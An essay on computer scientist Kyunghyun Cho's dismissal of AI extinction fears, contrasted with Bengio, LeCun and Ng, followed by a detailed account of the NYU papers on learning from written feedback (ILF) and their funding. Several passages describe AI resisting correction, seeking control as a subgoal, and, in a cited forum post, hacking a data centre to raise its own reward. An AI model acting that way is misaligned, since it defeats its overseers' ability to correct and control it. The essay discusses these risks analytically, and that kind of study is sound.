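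The public is worried too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Cho's description no longer fits, though these polls can't show what people believed when he spoke.

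### Effective altruism and the Center's funding

VentureBeat's interviewer suggested to Cho that effective altruists were funding petitions such as the Statement on AI Risk behind the scenes. An editor's note explained that the Center for AI Safety said it got over 90 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, prominent donors in effective altruism. Cho replied that the movement was "driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk". He thought too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex" and wanted to rescue everyone from a doom that only they could see and prevent.

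Donors can decide which worries get full-time staff and a press office, so the funding supports Cho's complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong. The soundness of an argument that a capable system would resist correction does not depend on who pays to publish it. Cho's claim that the movement drives "the whole thing" also leaves out how some signatories changed their minds. Bengio writes in his essay that Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made him more aware of the risk, and that the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made it seem near.

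Critics have raised the same objection to AI Impacts' survey. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little incentive to please its funders, and that much of the money was used to pay respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. That is a good reason to trust the answers, but money may be easy to find because some donors care about extinction, and those donors can influence which questions researchers are asked.

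### How Cho differs from LeCun and Ng

VentureBeat's headline describes Cho as "dismissing" extinction fears, a word that suits LeCun and Andrew Ng better. In a 2023 TIME interview titled *Yann LeCun*, LeCun stood by his description of the fears as "preposterous". He saw "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over". He argued that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are intelligent but lack it. He regarded safety as an engineering problem, like making airliners reliable. Designers would build in objectives that a system could not violate, much as legislators write laws for people.

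LeCun's point about dominance counters the idea that intelligence brings ambition, but not Bengio's argument about subgoals, in which a system seeks control because control is useful for whatever task it has. Built-in limits would address Bengio's argument if they worked, but LeCun said researchers hadn't "even begun to solve" the engineering problem because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. One weakness of the airliner comparison, which TIME's editors pointed out in a note, is that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers.

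Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that fear of extinction was leading to bad policy. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that he thought licensing AI would "crush innovation". He accused some large companies of spreading the fear to avoid competing with open-source AI. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is evidence that he was sincere, though a company could still exploit a sincere warning. Ng's accusation, like Cho's criticism of effective altruism, is about motives and doesn't show whether AI could cause extinction.

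Cho granted that a rogue AI could be dangerous and said his authority on such predictions was poorly calibrated, yet he called the story that AI is going to kill us all "incorrect". He did not argue that AI would lack dangerous goals or that engineers would know how to contain it. Calling the story incorrect is consistent with his admitted uncertainty if he meant that nobody is entitled to be so sure of it. Taken literally, however, "incorrect" is a confident prediction of the kind he said he avoided. Neither reading contradicts the Statement's signatories, who asked only for the risk to be a priority and did not say that extinction would happen. The argument that fame gives Hinton's and Bengio's fears no special authority applies equally to LeCun's and Ng's confidence.

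### Cho's outlook in 2026

Near the end of the March 2026 podcast, the host asked Cho how different the world would be in years or decades. Cho said he had "no clue", but guessed that the change would feel modest to people looking back, because he thought change always looks more dramatic in advance. He expected people in ten years to agree that life had changed, but not to have felt much of a break or to say they were living in a completely new world. He made this guess although he had agreed earlier in the conversation that AI was "definitely moving very fast".

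People get used to new technology quickly, so Cho may well be right about how the change will feel. But people can also get used to things that harm them, and nobody would be left to look back after an extinction. Cho attributed his guess partly to temperament. He said that Bengio, LeCun and others had grown up reading science fiction and he had not, so his imagination was "slightly down to earth".

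## The alignment papers Cho wrote with NYU colleagues

In the last week of March 2023, days after the pause letter and about two months before the VentureBeat interview, Cho and several NYU colleagues released two papers on alignment. Many people work on alignment because they fear losing control of AI, so it may seem an odd subject for someone so impatient with extinction talk. The papers introduced Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), in which people correct a model in words.

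### From comparisons to written comments

RLHF, which was then the usual way to teach a model what people want, has two stages. First, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Comparisons are quick to make, but each one records only which output the person preferred. Someone may prefer a summary because it is accurate or because it is short, and the reward model needs many more comparisons to learn which reason applies.

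Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried to learn more from each judgement by asking for a written comment. One round of ILF has five steps:

1. A model writes an output, such as a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person comments on what is wrong with it.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and drafts several revisions.
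4. A model judges how well each revision follows the comment, and the researchers keep the best one.
5. The researchers train the first model to write that revision when it sees only the post.

After training, the model should write the better summary without needing a comment first. People can then comment on its new summaries to start another round.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from an earlier version of the method. A woman wrote that her boyfriend had invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. The model's summary covered the invitation and her worry that accepting would imply she might one day become their daughter. A researcher commented that it should also mention that the relationship was just starting, that the couple had not discussed a future together, and that she could not spend the day with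 her own mother.

The model drafted 20 revisions. The winning one gave the lack of talk about the future as the reason she felt weird and added that she could not be with her own mother, but it left out how new the relationship was. Another draft included advice to go, which was not in the comment. When the researchers asked for a revision without showing the model the comment, it returned the original summary with only a capital letter and a comma added.

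In 2022 the researchers chose the revision whose meaning was closest to the comment. This stopped working when they hired other people to write comments, which were more varied, so in 2023 they asked a model whether each revision followed the comment, yes or no. A revision's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60 per cent and "No" 20 per cent, the score is 0.75. They averaged this score over five wordings of the question, because models are sensitive to phrasing.

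The training objective is simple. Write c for the post, y for the revision with the highest score, and Pθ(y | c) for the probability that a model with parameters θ writes y after reading c. Training searches for the θ that maximises

average over all posts of log Pθ(y | c).

The researchers derive this from a more general aim, which is for the model to write each possible summary x with a probability proportional to exp(β × R(x)). Here R(x) is the summary's score, and β sets how strongly the model favours better summaries. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so the researchers use the revisions as stand-ins. They assume that their procedure is about equally likely to produce each revision, and they let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the revision with the highest score. The model is then trained by ordinary imitation on that one revision for each post. Unlike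 RLHF, which pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, ILF has it copy particular texts that a person's comment helped to produce.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and are now mainly of historical interest. Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could use comments. They gave each model a sentence with up to ten insults and asked it to remove one to three of them and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. A version with 6.7 billion parameters was right 8.2 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2 per cent, so the researchers used only the largest models after that.

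For the main experiment, they hired annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on the worst fault of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The data and the human evaluations cost about $40,000. On average, a comparison took about a minute and a comment about three minutes. Writing an ideal summary took only about 13 seconds longer than commenting, so comments saved hardly any time on this task.

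The researchers trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions and, for comparison, on the annotators' ideal summaries. In place of full RLHF, they trained a reward model on the annotators' comparisons and used it for best-of-64 sampling, in which a model writes 64 summaries and the reward model picks one. Other people then ranked the results against human-written summaries, with ties counting as half a win.

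| Method, with 5,000 training examples | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| ILF and best-of-64 sampling | 50.8% |
| Best-of-64 sampling without ILF | 45.1% |
| ILF alone | 36.0% |
| Training on human summaries | 35.4% |

The combined method matched the human summaries, but the reward model contributed more than ILF did. Adding the reward model to ILF raised the result by almost 15 points, while adding ILF to best-of-64 sampling raised it by less than 6. Best-of-64 sampling alone also beat one round of ILF, but it required generating 64 summaries for each one used.

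ILF's lead over training on human summaries is surprising, because evaluators rated the human summaries well above the revisions. The researchers suggest that the revisions were easier for GPT-3 to imitate. But the lead was only 0.6 points here and 2.4 points in a separate evaluation, too small to be sure of. The selection step was also weak. The revision the model chose beat a randomly chosen one 56 per cent of the time, whereas taking the longest revision would have won 65 per cent.

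The companion paper, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), had clearer results. The NYU researcher Samuel Bowman joined as a co-author, and the team applied ILF to short Python programs. Selecting good revisions is easier with code because a test can show whether a revised program works. The researchers collected people's comments on failed programs and trained one copy of a 6.1-billion-parameter model on 44 examples of how to make repairs. That copy produced working programs for 78 further problems, and the researchers then trained another copy on those programs.

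The success rate for a single attempt at a test problem rose from 26 to 36 per cent. Training on programs that people had corrected themselves gave 33 per cent, and training on the benchmark's own solutions gave 22 per cent, which was worse than no training. When an OpenAI model wrote both the comments and the corrections, the best result was 25 per cent. Its comments were often useless, and some merely praised the faulty code ("Great job!"). The experiment also suggests that a model can learn to use comments with fewer than 175 billion parameters, since training on the 44 repairs raised the success rate of single repairs from 2 to 19 per cent.

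Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) merged the two papers into a journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. Their abstract reports a gain in coding from 22 to 36 per cent, which looks larger because the baseline is the model trained on the benchmark's solutions. They acknowledge that they tested only short outputs and designed a separate scoring method for each task, and that a model trained over several rounds may lose what it learned earlier.

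A more basic limit is that someone has to notice what is wrong with the output. Most people can do this for a summary of a Reddit post, but not for a long proof or a plan by a system that knows more than they do. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Chen and colleagues describe ILF as "a weak version of scalable oversight", because people can improve a model by judging its work without doing it themselves.

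### What became of written feedback

ILF did not replace RLHF, but the idea of training on revised outputs lasted. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, starts with a step very like a round of ILF, except that a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Other researchers have changed how comments are used in training. Abadal, Dhuliawala and colleagues reported in a July 2024 workshop paper, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, that even comments generated by simple rules reduced toxic output 62 per cent more than PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

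By 2025, developers were relying much more on models to criticise outputs and on automatic checks for mathematics and code. This removes most of the cost of human comments, as Chen and colleagues had expected when models improved. Their finding that people wrote better comments than a model did applies to the models of 2022 and may not hold in 2026. But a model can miss the same errors as the model it criticises, so cheaper automated feedback isn't necessarily right.

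In January 2024 Cho also co-wrote *Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and NYU, in which a model replaces human judgement by scoring its own answers and then training on the resulting preferences. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, which he co-wrote with Chen and others later that year, tested the common belief that preference training teaches a model to give the answer people prefer a higher probability than the one they reject. Most of the leading models tested did so less than 60 per cent of the time on common datasets, when guessing would give 50. A model can therefore write better answers after alignment training without having learned the ranking its developers meant to teach, which is a reason to check what such training achieves.

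### How the researchers justified the work

The two 2023 papers address faults that users could already see. Scheurer and colleagues begin by describing misinformation, offensive language and inaccurate summaries, while Chen and colleagues begin with bugs and security holes in code. Neither paper gives human extinction as a reason for the research.

The researchers go further in *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, a post about both papers on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. They write that it is hard to specify what a model should do, and that mistakes can lead to "catastrophic outcomes". They worry that RLHF encourages a model to maximise its score in any way it can, which might lead to "dangerous instrumental subgoals". Their extreme example is a model that hacks a data centre to set its own reward very high. This is close to Bengio's argument about subgoals.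 The researchers suggest that written feedback could lower the risk by telling the model how to change instead of leaving it to find its own route to a high score.

The experiments do not test that suggestion, because they did not check whether a model trained with ILF was less likely to deceive people or resist correction than one trained with RLHF. GPT-3 would also have been a poor subject for such a test. The post acknowledges that ILF has the same oversight problem as RLHF and may not be reliable unless that problem is solved.

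The post does not necessarily reflect Cho's view. It appears among the posts on the forum profile of Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote both papers, and it mentions Cho only in the papers' author lists. Co-writing a paper does not commit Cho to everything a colleague writes to promote it, particularly on a forum whose readers already care about catastrophe.

### The co-authors and their funding

Several of Cho's co-authors belonged to organisations that take extreme risks seriously. On the summarisation paper, Jérémy Scheurer, Korbak, Jun Shern Chan and Ethan Perez all listed both NYU and FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Perez also listed Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the Statement on AI Risk two months later. By the time of the journal version, Bowman listed Anthropic too, and Scheurer had moved to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Cho listed NYU, Genentech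 and a programme of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute.

Perez was Cho's closest link to this group. Cho and Douwe Kiela supervised his doctorate at NYU, and the three had written a 2021 paper on how to test language models that learn from a few examples.

Some of the funding for the summarisation paper came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement that also provided most of the Center for AI Safety's funding. According to the acknowledgements, it paid for Scheurer's and Chan's work on the paper and supported Perez with a fellowship. It also funded Bowman, as did Apple and Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The acknowledgements list Cho's funders as the US National Science Foundation, Samsung, Hyundai and 42dot, a vehicle-software company, but not Open Philanthropy. OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models and credits to use them.

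### Whether the papers conflict with Cho's criticism

One could accuse Cho of inconsistency. He complained that effective altruism was driving the talk about extinction, but he had just published alignment research with people the movement's main grant-maker supported, including his former student. He also co-wrote a paper that presents its method as a step towards scalable oversight, a problem people study largely because they expect AI to outgrow human judgement. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is even harder to reconcile with the interview. It starts from the premise that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and it came out about seven months after Cho called AGI a magic wand that stops people thinking critically.

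A person can want a model to summarise a post accurately without believing that later models may kill everyone. ILF would be useful even if there were no chance of extinction, because people already rely on summaries and code that contain mistakes. Correcting those mistakes also fits Cho's preference for small, tangible benefits. In the published interview, he objected to the publicity that extinction was getting and to the neglect of problems that AI was already causing, but he did not call alignment research a waste of time. The 2023 experiments dealt with some of these existing problems. Even the premise about superhuman agents need not involve danger, since a system can outperform people at a task without threatening them.

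The second reading is therefore more convincing. The papers show that Cho took the faults of language models seriously, but not that he privately shared the signatories' fears. They also don't give him grounds for dismissing those fears. The method works only while people, or some other reliable judge, can tell good outputs from bad ones, and Bengio worries about systems for which nobody can do that.

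The funding fits less easily with Cho's claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms. Open Philanthropy paid researchers to make summaries more accurate, probably partly because it was worried about much more powerful systems. Concern about a distant danger therefore brought money to a present problem. A few grants can't show how the movement's spending affected the whole field, but they do show that the same work can address both concerns. A commenter on the forum post saw a risk in that overlap, thinking the core method would be helpful but worrying that a paper on generating accurate code emphasized the dangerous side of a dual-use ability. If extinction is a serious risk, making models more capable could add to it, whereas on Cho's priorities better code is one of the benefits he wanted people to notice.
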